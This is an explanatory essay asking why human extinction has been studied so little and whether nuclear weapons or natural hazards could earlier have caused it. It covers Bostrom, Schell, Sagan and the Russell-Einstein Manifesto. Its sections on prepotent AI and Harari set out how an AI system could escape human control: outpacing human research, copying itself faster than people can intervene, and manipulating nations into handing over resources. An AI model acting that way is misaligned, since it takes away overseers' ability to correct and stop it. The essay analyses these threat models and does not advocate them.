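# Why human extinction has been studied so little, and whether any past technology could have caused it

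## The argument and its terms

Human extinction is the death of every human being, with no descendants left. Religions and novels have dealt with the end of the world for a very long time, but scholars came to the subject late. *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter, dates methodical study of human extinction and global catastrophe to roughly the past two decades and says the field is still fairly small despite rapid recent growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field much of its vocabulary. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he found it surprising, given the stakes, how little systematic work anyone had done. In a later essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that humanity had not spent even a few million dollars on thinking about its own survival.

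One explanation is that, until recently, there was no such danger to study. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Researchers have studied human extinction less than they have studied smaller risks.
2. No technology before advanced AI could have caused extinction without human agency, that is, unless people carried it out.
3. Nuclear weapons come nearest, and even they fall short: people have to fire them, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.
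4. Therefore the absence of a threat explains the neglect.

This is the absence-of-threat explanation. Writers tend to put forward its parts separately. Bostrom came close to stating all of it in 2002, when he suggested that the subject was neglected partly because many of the gravest risks come from future technologies, which people had only recently begun to understand. But he supports the explanation at most in part, since he also gave two other reasons for the neglect (the subject is speculative and crosses disciplines, and people dislike thinking about it) and counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk.

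The contrast with AI comes from other sources. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a London audience that atom bombs could not make decisions and that a human being decided to bomb Hiroshima. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that no other human activity is as dangerous. Neither man was trying to explain a gap in the academic literature.

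### Three claims in one argument

The argument combines three claims: there has been little research on human extinction, no technology before AI could have caused it, and researchers don't study a danger much until a technology makes it real. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

Each of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. If the arsenals of the 1980s could have killed everyone, but academics avoided the subject because it was depressing and no university department was responsible for it, only the claim about research would be true. If no weapon ever came close, but scholars wrote many books about the end of humanity because the idea frightened them, only the claim about technology would be true. If the weapons were deadly enough and scholars turned to extinction as the stockpiles grew, only the claim about causes would be true, because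 research would have followed the threat.

The argument's error would be hardest to detect if there was little research and no threat, but academics would have ignored a threat too. Every premise would be true and the conclusion would still be false. The absence of two things does not show that one was missing because of the other. Better evidence would come from looking at whether research increased over time when the threat rose, or when people thought it had.

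Natural events could have caused human extinction even when no technology could. Bostrom wrote that humanity probably faced no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, except from comets and asteroids. He estimated that a body a kilometre or more across hits Earth about once every half a million years, and an object would probably have to be at least that big to wipe out the species. Such impacts were very rare, and nobody could have done anything about them.

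### Extinction and its neighbours

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction strictly, as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. By this definition, even a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. The words "with no descendants left" exclude a case that hardly anyone worries about, in which people gradually evolve, or re-engineer themselves, into another species. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, says such a change need not be a catastrophe, so he defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth.

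Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills almost everyone but leaves enough people for the population to recover. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of people. More than 800,000 would survive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. According to the same article, a nuclear war would probably also leave survivors who could revive it.

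The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, because only total destruction prevents all the history still to come. He expected most people to disagree. The distinction is needed even if one rejects Parfit's valuation, since the claim that nuclear weapons "fall short" depends partly on what happens to the last 1 percent.

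Existential risk is a wider category than extinction. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he divided it into four classes, one of which is extinction. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it in a good form but then ruins its prospects. A nuclear war that left scattered survivors who never rebuilt would therefore be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. However, IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* notes that writers more often use the phrase for extinction alone. The sentence "nuclear war is an existential risk" is ambiguous as a result, because on Bostrom's definition it can be true even if nuclear war could never kill everyone.

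A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world. Bostrom's essay for IEET gives a rough scale of tens or hundreds of millions of deaths. Extinction is the most extreme case, and most risks in this category are much less severe.

### Nuclear weapons, arsenals and nuclear winter

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, and more powerful designs also use that explosion to fuse light nuclei. It kills by blast, heat and radiation. An arsenal is a state's stock of such weapons, along with the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine states with arsenals held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute that publishes their count, reports that about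 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft.

Blast and fire from even thousands of warheads would leave much of the Earth's surface untouched. The argument that nuclear war could cause extinction therefore has to rest on effects that spread beyond the targets, such as radioactive fallout and especially nuclear winter, the global cooling that would occur if soot from burning cities rose into the upper atmosphere and blocked sunlight. Crops would fail, and people would starve in countries that no bomb hit. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the warnings to a series of major studies that scientists undertook in the 1980s as the American and Soviet arsenals grew. Researchers disagree about how many people would die.

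### Three meanings of "without human agency"

The phrase "without human agency" can mean at least three things, and the argument looks stronger under some of these meanings than others.

An outcome is *unintended* if nobody chooses it. If a cook forgets a pan of oil on the stove and burns down the kitchen, the loss is unintended, even though the cook could have smothered the flames with a lid.

A process is *unstoppable* if, once begun, it needs no further human decision and people cannot halt it. Someone who deliberately levers a boulder off a hilltop cannot stop it halfway down by changing their mind. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define the term more precisely for AI: a technology's effect on the world is unstoppable if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly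 agreed that they should. Changing the form of the effect does not count as stopping it. They give the example of a virus that destroys a large organism. The virus need not be more generally intelligent than its host, as long as it copies itself faster than the immune system can respond.

A technology can also be *self-directed*, meaning that it selects the actions that lead to the outcome. A passenger in a driverless taxi names an address, and the car chooses the lanes and when to brake. The passenger wanted the journey and can end it early, so the journey is neither unintended nor unstoppable. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Harari said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, but AI is a knife that can decide for itself (The News, *When AI decides*, 2026).

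People easily confuse the last two, since both describe something its makers no longer control. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes them with the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and keep from spreading, but isn't *trying* to spread or working against the people trying to contain it.

The claim that no earlier technology could cause extinction without human agency depends on what "without human agency" means. If it means self-directed, the claim is close to a truism, since bombs don't choose their targets. It also explains rather little, because a danger can deserve study even if it doesn't make choices. If the phrase means unstoppable, the claim is open to doubt, because nobody can retrieve soot once it reaches the upper atmosphere. If it means unintended, the claim looks weaker still. A commander who orders a strike on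 enemy cities means to destroy those cities, not to starve the rest of the world with the smoke. Whether a nuclear winter could cause extinction is a factual question. But if it could, the extinction would be both unintended and unstoppable, and the only human agency involved would be the decision to fire.

Being able to stop a process does not guarantee that anyone will. Critch and Krueger set aside a class of cases in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does.

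### Two meanings of "possible"

"Could have caused extinction" is ambiguous too. An outcome was *possible in fact* if the laws of nature and the technology of the time allowed it. It was *possible for all anyone knew* if informed people at the time could not rule it out, even if later work showed it was impossible.

The standard example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some of those involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom nonetheless lists the test as the first man-made existential risk, because he thinks "some subjective probability" of disaster is enough for a risk to exist, whatever anyone discovers afterwards. He later gave the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for you if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives inside.

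This isn't just a verbal point, because a reassuring calculation may itself be wrong. Bostrom's 2013 paper makes the argument in general terms, and the arithmetic is simple:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound analysis) × P(sound analysis) + P(disaster | flawed analysis) × P(flawed analysis)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a crucial flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. This argument follows Bostrom's structure with invented numbers. Not everyone accepts that this is the right kind of probability to use, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* treats the choice as an open question.

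The same distinction explains why two of Bostrom's claims about nuclear war can both be true, though they look inconsistent. In the essay for IEET he judged that current stockpiles were probably too small to cause extinction even in an all-out war. In 2002 he had written that such a war is an existential risk if we can't be sure it would not exterminate humankind.

Researchers choose their subjects by what they believe, so beliefs about the threat of extinction matter more for explaining its neglect than whether the threat was real. If informed people in the 1950s thought the bomb might kill everyone, a later proof that this was impossible would not explain why their universities ignored the subject. Similarly, a technology that could have ended humanity, but that nobody suspected, would have left extinction just as unstudied as no threat at all. The absence-of-threat explanation is therefore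 about the absence of a *credible* threat, and it has to fit the beliefs of each period as well as the physics.

### Four views of the neglect

There are four competing views, though some can be combined. For example, a person might think both that no threat existed and that academics would have ignored one anyway.

- On the absence-of-threat explanation, technology before advanced AI gave researchers no cause to study extinction.
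- Others hold that nuclear weapons already threatened extinction, as Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein did in the joint manifesto that The New York Review of Books recalls for its warning of "universal death", so the danger came decades before the research.
- A third group blames human minds, incentives and the way universities divide up knowledge, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) supplies an economic variant in which acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.
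- Finally, some deny that there is any neglect to explain, because in their view extinction already gets about as much study as it deserves.

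## The view that earlier technology gave researchers no cause to study extinction

The strongest version of the absence-of-threat explanation draws on several writers, some of whom would reject its conclusion. The argument is roughly that natural events could have killed everyone but were very unlikely to in any given century, and for most of history people could have done nothing about them. Technology before AI could kill enormous numbers of people, but it did nothing until someone used it, and its effects would have ended while some people were still alive. On this view, a scholar who ignored human extinction in 1900, or even in 1970, was using their time sensibly.

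### How dangerous is nature?

Humanity's own survival is evidence about natural risk. Critch and Krueger point out that nature has changed little in the past 10,000 years and has not killed everyone in any of those 100 centuries, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do so in the next one. They put a number on this with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its track record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

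P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the record, every chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible. The extra 1 and 2 come from that assumption and keep the estimate above zero for things that have never happened. With no extinctions in 100 centuries, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1 percent a century. Critch and Krueger call this a naive use of the rule and treat 1 percent as a maximum.

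The figure is high mainly because they started counting from so late a date. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, and 2,000 centuries without an extinction would give 1/2,002, or about 0.05 percent. The formula uses only the length of the record and no information about asteroids or volcanoes.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used longer records and asked a slightly different question: how high could the natural risk have been without making our survival a freakish piece of luck? If the risk is constant at a rate μ per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they consider higher rates almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower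 than that, but it could be higher. They repeated the calculation with other starting points:

| Start of the record | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so far | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years ago (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
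| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The most optimistic of these bounds, 1 in 870,000 a year, comes to about 1 in 8,700 a century. That is some 85 times lower than the Laplace estimate, but the two figures don't conflict, because the lower one is based on a record 200 times as long. The 1 in 8,700 is an upper bound, so the real risk could be far lower, and a best guess would be even further below the Laplace estimate.

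Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, occurring about every 17,000 years by one estimate, but they evidently don't kill everyone. The worst eruption of the past two million years was at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether the estimate is biased because only survivors can make it, and concluded that the bias is probably small.

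Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects to the assumption that the risk is constant. Asteroids hit Earth about as often as they did 100,000 years ago, but people now live very differently. For most of history, a solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have done people almost no harm, but today it could damage power grids and satellites. A disease that once killed off an isolated band and left no archaeological trace could now spread around the world on planes. Baum also imagines a future population that has no subsistence farmers and suffers a catastrophe only they could survive.

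The objection is strongest against claims about the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its modern global form is much younger, so 200,000 years of survival by foragers is little evidence that it is robust. The objection is weaker against the claim about extinction. Baum accepts that the species probably did not survive this long by mere coincidence, and a solar storm that destroys the electricity supply does not kill people who never had electricity. Disease is the difficult case, because Baum thinks the historical record is compatible even with a high chance of extinction from natural pandemics today.

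Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated part of this. They calculate that natural disease could have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year only if modern conditions had multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 on their most optimistic bound. Most of the danger would then come from modern conditions rather than nature. This defends the claim that nature is fairly safe, but it is a problem for the absence-of-threat explanation, because if air travel can turn a local epidemic into a threat to the species, then a technology older than AI is part of the threat.

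Humanity's survival so far is good evidence that nature is not very dangerous, but almost no evidence either way about a new technology. Baum estimates the annual probability of an event that has never happened with a rough formula, P = 1/(3n), where *n* is the number of years without one. For 200,000 years of natural hazards, it gives about 2 in a million. For nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when he wrote, it gives about 4 in 1,000. The second number is larger only because the record is shorter. By the same formula, anything invented a year ago has a 1 in 3 chance per year of ending the species, however harmless it is. Anyone who thinks earlier technology was no threat therefore has to argue from how it worked.

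### The short reach of human power

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the explanation something like a foundation, though he was writing about ethics. Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. Man ploughs the Earth year after year, but she is "deathless" and "unwearied". He nets fish, and the sea stays full. Jonas argues that people in the ancient world saw their effect on nature as superficial. They could ruin a city, but the conditions of life would continue without their help. Ethics therefore dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, and no earlier ethical system had to consider whether the human race would exist in the far future, because nobody had the power to affect that.

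If Jonas is right, the neglect of extinction before modern technology needs no psychological explanation. However, he dates the change much too early for the absence-of-threat explanation. He thought that by 1973 technology already had irreversible and cumulative effects, and could destroy the conditions on which everything else depended. An essay in the New Statesman (2017) places a break at Hiroshima, before which countries could play nationalist politics without destroying civilisation. Salon (2023) describes four abrupt shifts in Western thinking about extinction, the first in the mid-nineteenth century, before which most people assumed that humanity was indestructible. All three sources fit the idea that people think about extinction when they discover a new way in which they are vulnerable to it, but none supports the idea that AI was the first such discovery.

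### Tools and agents

The explanation can put the break at AI only if AI differs in some way from all earlier technology. Harari told Bruce Edwards, in a December 2024 interview for the International Monetary Fund, that "an atom bomb could not decide who to bomb; AI can." He called AI the first technology in history that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he contrasts AI with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it.

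His terms have shifted a little. In the September 2023 speech that Taylor reported, he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". By January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told the audience at Davos that AI is an agent, not just another tool. He illustrated this with Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries did so, then decided that they liked the country and took it over, which a tool such as a sword could not do.

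Applying this argument to extinction requires the further premise that hardly anyone wants to kill the whole species. If that is true, and a tool does only what people use it for, then a tool can cause extinction only through a person who has a strong reason to stop. An agent can cause extinction without such a person. This is a decent argument about deliberate killing, but it doesn't cover side effects, because a person can choose to use a tool without choosing all the consequences.

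Harari's fears are also broader than extinction. In 2023 he said that by "the end of human history" he meant the end of the period in which human beings dominate, and his examples include financial devices that nobody understands and totalitarian empires run by AI. People could survive all of these. He gives a reason to think AI differs in kind from a bomb, but this does not show that a bomb could never have killed everyone.

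### Prepotent technology

Critch and Krueger draw the contrast more carefully, without asking whether a machine is an agent. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the human habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that is both significant enough and unstoppable. The transformation must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and it must be impossible to stop even if everyone alive agreed to stop it.

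They describe three capabilities that might make a technology prepotent:

- *Technological autonomy*: an AI system does research and engineering better than the world's leading scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. It could then build prepotent systems, or expand its own activity until people could no longer contend with it, much as other animals cannot contend with human industry.
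- *Replication speed*: AI systems copy themselves and use up physical resources too fast for civilisation to intervene.
- *Social acumen*: a system persuades or manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger note how much one man's speeches did to bring about the Holocaust.

A prepotent technology need not kill anyone by definition. The link to extinction is what they call the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperature, air pressure and radiation within certain limits. Machines can work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. If something transforms the Earth on a large scale and nobody can stop it, there are many ways for it to push one of these conditions past what people can bear. Each particular way is unlikely, but only one has to happen. Suppose there were 50 of them, each with a 3 percent chance and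 all independent. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 percent. (These figures are invented, and the real pathways would not be independent.)

The argument is weakest in its assumption about where the technology comes from. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But engineers don't pick AI systems at random, and most of them want to survive. Critch and Krueger accept this and say that the danger depends on how much coordinated care goes into the design. They mention a theory that tightly coupled, complex systems should be expected to fail catastrophically, and contrast it with research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. They don't claim to know which is the better guide.

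Critch and Krueger defined prepotence for AI, but its two conditions are also a useful test for older technology: the technology must change the planet at least as much as humanity has, and humanity must be unable to stop it. Farming and steam power meet the first condition, since their effects are part of humanity's own impact. They fail the second, because people in 1850 could have shut down every steam engine if they had all agreed to. People can also stop a warhead while it is in its silo, but they can't stop the smoke from a burning city once it is high in the atmosphere. The case against counting nuclear weapons therefore has to be that the change would be too small or too brief. Soot eventually falls back to Earth, and anyone who holds out until then has survived it, whereas a self-sustaining AI system might go on changing the planet indefinitely. This difference in duration seems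 a better reason to single out AI than the fact that bombs can't choose targets.

The argument is still not decisive, because human fragility also makes nuclear weapons more of an extinction threat. A long, dark winter would threaten the warmth and food people need to survive. But people with stone tools lived through swings in and out of ice ages, so the range of conditions people can tolerate is not that narrow. The open question is whether any pre-AI technology could push conditions outside that range everywhere, for long enough to kill the last survivors. Critch and Krueger disagree with the absence-of-threat explanation, and list nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change among the ways human activity could cause extinction this century.

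In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained why computer scientists find extinction even harder to discuss than racial bias in algorithms, which they had been slow to admit even though it was in plain view. "Extinction has never been present or else we wouldn't be having this conversation," he said. This sounds like an endorsement of the view that earlier technology gave researchers no cause to study extinction, but he meant that extinction has never happened, which would be just as true of a species that had spent seventy years one accident away from destruction. Critch also put much of the blame on a scientific culture that talks only about benefits, which is a rival explanation.

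### AI since 2020

These sources date from different stages of AI's rapid development. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger judged that existing AI systems were too limited, both in what they could do and in where people used them, to pose any existential risk. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that some researchers asked him how he could worry about extinction when robots couldn't yet tie knots or fold laundry.

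ChatGPT came out more than two years after the 2020 verdict. By the end of 2026, companies were using AI systems as agents that carry out long software and research tasks with little supervision. These systems are a step towards technological autonomy, although none yet outperforms the world's scientists, engineers and industry combined. The 2020 verdict was about systems that nobody would now call advanced, so it can't settle whether the systems of 2026 are dangerous.

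The absence-of-threat explanation depends on when the threat began. If it begins only when a prepotent technology arrives, it has not begun yet, but if it began when informed people started to think such a technology was coming, it predates ChatGPT. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

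### Three predictions

If the absence-of-threat explanation is right, there should have been little study of extinction before a technology capable of causing it existed or was a credible prospect. Isolated warnings are compatible with this. In 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing expected that machines would eventually "take control", and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines too fast for people to interfere with. Yet in 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Seventy years of warnings without a research programme would be expected if scholars wait for the technology, but also if they avoid the subject for other reasons, so this history is only weak evidence for the explanation.

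Research on extinction should then increase once the technology appears or experts expect it. This prediction is more useful because the timing can turn out to be wrong. An increase in the 2010s and 2020s that focused on AI would fit, as would one that began shortly before the technology became dangerous, provided expert opinion had changed first. In 2020, Critch's impression was that at least 30 percent of the researchers he might meet at a leading machine-learning conference would admit that the risk could be real, compared with roughly none six years earlier. The claim that there was nothing to study until AI would be hard to reconcile with a surge of work on extinction in the 1950s or 1980s, or with an increase that followed a large donation without any change in how people viewed the danger.

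The view's riskiest prediction is that researchers will not neglect a threat they plainly recognise. Nuclear weapons are the obvious test. Harari says that the dangers of nuclear technology were easy to understand because everyone could imagine nuclear war, while AI creates hundreds of threatening scenarios that are hard to picture. If informed people during the Cold War believed that a nuclear war might kill everyone, and scholars still neglected the question of extinction, the absence-of-threat explanation fails for that period, even if the belief was mistaken. Its defenders could reply that people recognised the danger of nuclear war but not the danger of extinction. They would need to support this reply with evidence from what people said and wrote at the time, because inferring that people saw no threat from the lack of research would assume what is in dispute.

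## The view that nuclear weapons already threatened extinction

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell released *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Albert Einstein and nine other scholars had also signed. It said that, according to the best authorities, a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories feared fallout. A bomb exploded near the ground throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and these sink back slowly as dust or rain. A test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 had shown that they could spread much further than anyone had supposed.

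The signatories distinguished extinction from near-extinction as sharply as Parfit later did. They thought the world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, so they counted the loss of great cities among the "minor disasters" of such a war. They also acknowledged that no expert called the worst outcome certain but none could rule it out, so extinction was possible as far as anyone knew. But they left out this uncertainty when they asked the world to choose between ending the human race and renouncing war.

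After this it is hard to argue that informed people in the 1950s saw no threat of extinction. A defender of the absence-of-threat explanation could say that only a few people saw the threat. The signatories themselves complained that the public still thought in terms of ruined cities, and that "mankind" felt too vague and abstract for people to realise that they were in danger themselves. But most of the eleven signatories were leading scientists addressing other scientists.

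Brian Martin, an Australian mathematician and peace activist, wrote in *The fate of extinction arguments* (1983) that many people had believed for decades that a major nuclear war could kill most or all of humanity, yet nobody before 1982 had presented a detailed scientific argument for it. If he was right, a widely recognised threat went without serious study, contrary to the absence-of-threat explanation. His account is limited evidence, however, because "most or all" does not separate near-extinction from extinction, and because he thought the belief was false.

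### Anders on a danger too large to feel

In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders divided history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal. In the second, which he associated with the Nazi extermination camps, all men are exterminable. In the third, mankind as a whole is exterminable.

Anders thought the third chapter changed what it means to die. People used to die inside a larger human world that would continue without them, and they could hope to be remembered. If mankind perished, nobody would be left to remember anything. He concluded that the past would then die a second time, because a past that nobody remembers is no different from one that never happened. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, written in 1957, he counted past generations among those the bomb could kill. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, since a battle that everyone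 has forgotten still took place. But extinction would end all memory, which is bad enough to support his argument.

Anders is more persuasive on why people don't react. He argued that our power to destroy has outgrown our power to imagine and feel. In his view, people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city out of existence. He called this mismatch the "Promethean gap" (Fuchs, *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*). He thought the division of labour makes it worse, because each specialist does a small job conscientiously and nobody feels responsible for the result.

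If he was right, people might ignore the threat of extinction because it is so large, so their silence would not show that they saw no threat. However, he supported this claim with examples and introspection, and assumed that the bombs could kill everyone. His essay shows what an informed person believed in 1956, but it isn't evidence of what the weapons could do.

### When the danger began

People who think nuclear weapons created a threat of extinction disagree about when it began. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord dates a new period of history from the first atomic test, in July 1945. He doesn't think nuclear weapons are likely to wipe out humanity. He roughly estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century, which includes collapses from which survivors never recover.

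The American journalist Jonathan Schell, in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), also wrote that extinction had been on the world's political agenda since the first nuclear explosion. But he distinguished between knowing how to destroy the species and having enough weapons to do it. He could not say whether or when humanity had reached the second stage, only that it had entered a "zone of uncertainty" with some 20,000 megatons in existence (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) wrote that several hundred million deaths had until recently seemed a reasonable upper limit for a nuclear war, but that the death of everyone now seemed possible.

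The year 1945 is therefore a poor choice for the date when humanity gained the means to cause its own extinction. The United States had only a handful of bombs that year, too few to end the species. It is better treated as the date when thoughtful people could first see that nuclear weapons might eventually provide those means.

The proposed cause of extinction changed too. In 1955 it was fallout, in 1982 Schell put most weight on damage to the ozone layer, and in 1983 Sagan wrote about darkness and cold. The reach of fallout had surprised the designers of the Bikini test, and scientists discovered the danger to ozone only in the 1970s, while thinking about supersonic aircraft. Schell thought these surprises were a reason to worry, because he saw no reason to assume that scientists had found the last such effect. A sceptic could object that the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons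 for it kept changing.

New findings can also be reassuring, so past surprises are a good reason to distrust precise forecasts but a weaker reason to expect the worst. Martin, for example, pointed out that both superpowers were replacing very large warheads with smaller ones, which put little of the ozone-destroying gas into the stratosphere.

### Schell's argument

Schell's book was a bestseller and gave the moral argument its best-known form. It has five steps:

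1. Nobody understands the Earth well enough to predict what a full-scale nuclear war would do to it, and nobody can find out by experiment, because there is only one Earth and we live on it.
2. The known effects are so severe, and could interact in so many ways, that such a war could cause extinction, though it might not.
3. Extinction differs in kind from every other loss, because it ends all human purposes and prevents all future generations from being born. The stake is, "humanly speaking, infinite".
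4. A fraction of infinity is still infinity, so the possibility of extinction is morally the same as the certainty of it.
5. People must therefore act as though they knew that using nuclear weapons would end the species.

Schell made modest factual claims. He considered it "exceedingly unlikely" that blast and radiation would directly kill every person on Earth. He thought the danger was that a war might, as a side effect, leave the planet unfit for human life. He also listed reasons extinction might not happen: there might be no war, the two sides might not use all their weapons, the global effects might be moderate, and the natural world might withstand even severe ones.

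Extinction requires all four of these hopes to fail, so the chances multiply. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of war is 1 in 10, the chance that the two sides then use all their weapons is 1 in 2, the chance of severe global effects after that is 1 in 5, and the chance that these effects kill everyone is 1 in 10. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 1,000. Schell gave no such figure, and his argument didn't need one because of steps 3 and 4.

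Schell supported step 3 by comparing two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and perhaps repopulate the Earth. In the other, a chemical sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so nobody dies early but the species dies out. A nuclear extinction would involve both the deaths of everyone alive and the absence of everyone who would have been born later. The sterilisation case involves only the second loss. Schell called the death of mankind a "second death".

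Schell's phrase resembles Anders's writing. According to *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2021), Anders backed a German magazine's accusation of plagiarism against Schell, but a court cleared him. Anders's essay uses the image to describe the past dying again, while Schell was mainly concerned with the people who would never be born.

### Whether the argument proves too much

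The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had run American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons under President Carter, rejected step 4 in 1986 as "a verbal sleight-of-hand". Van Munster and Sylvest, who quote him, argue that Schell was more nuanced than such critics allowed. That is true of Schell's later proposals, but step 4 is still faulty.

An expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size:

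expected loss = *p* × *L*

If *L* is infinite, the expected loss is infinite whether *p* is one in ten or one in a trillion. Every policy that carries any chance of extinction is then equally bad. Nye (2023) argues in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that a country that gives up its weapons alone could embolden aggressors. If there is even a tiny chance that this leads to a war that kills everyone, disarming also has an infinite expected loss, so we can't use the argument to choose between disarming and keeping the weapons.

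Schell's argument that humanity can never unlearn how to build the bomb makes the difficulty worse. Even if a world council destroyed every warhead, weapons factory and blueprint, people could rebuild them all within a few decades, so the risk would never reach zero. By the arithmetic of step 4, a world with no warheads would therefore be exactly as bad as a world with 20,000 megatons of them.

Schell plainly thought that probabilities matter, because his proposal in *The Abolition* (1984) makes sense only if they do. As van Munster and Sylvest describe it, he wanted states to abolish their nuclear weapons and rely on the knowledge of how to rebuild them as a deterrent. The aim was to accept a smaller risk in place of a larger one.

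Martin also objected that the plea to recognise how final extinction would be applies equally to anything else that might cause it. He suspected that biological warfare, genetic engineering and some ecological changes were more dangerous than nuclear war. The plea also gives no guidance on what to do. The argument's defect is that an infinite stake gives no way to divide attention between the dangers. Applying to several dangers is not itself a defect, since several may deserve attention.

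One repair is to stop multiplying and instead make the chance of extinction as small as possible before considering anything else. This would favour a disarmed world if disarmament lowered the risk. But it would also oblige people to accept universal poverty to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Nye proposes instead that we owe future generations roughly equal access to important values such as life and liberty. This requires a high chance of survival but not the absence of all risk.

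### Sagan's finite version

Sagan put a large but finite number on the future lives that extinction would prevent. He supposed that the population would stay constant, that people would live about 100 years, and that humanity would last about ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes. With roughly five billion people alive at a time, the total is 500 trillion people yet to be born. The loss from a war that killed 500 million people would be a millionth as large.

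For anyone who accepts these numbers, even a small chance of extinction can matter more than the immediate deaths. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the expected loss of future lives would be 500 billion, a thousand times the immediate deaths. At 1 in a million, the two would be equal, and at 1 in a billion, the chance of extinction would hardly affect the calculation. Sagan's argument therefore holds for small probabilities, but not for arbitrarily small ones. He seems to have recognised this, because he advised contemplating the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small".

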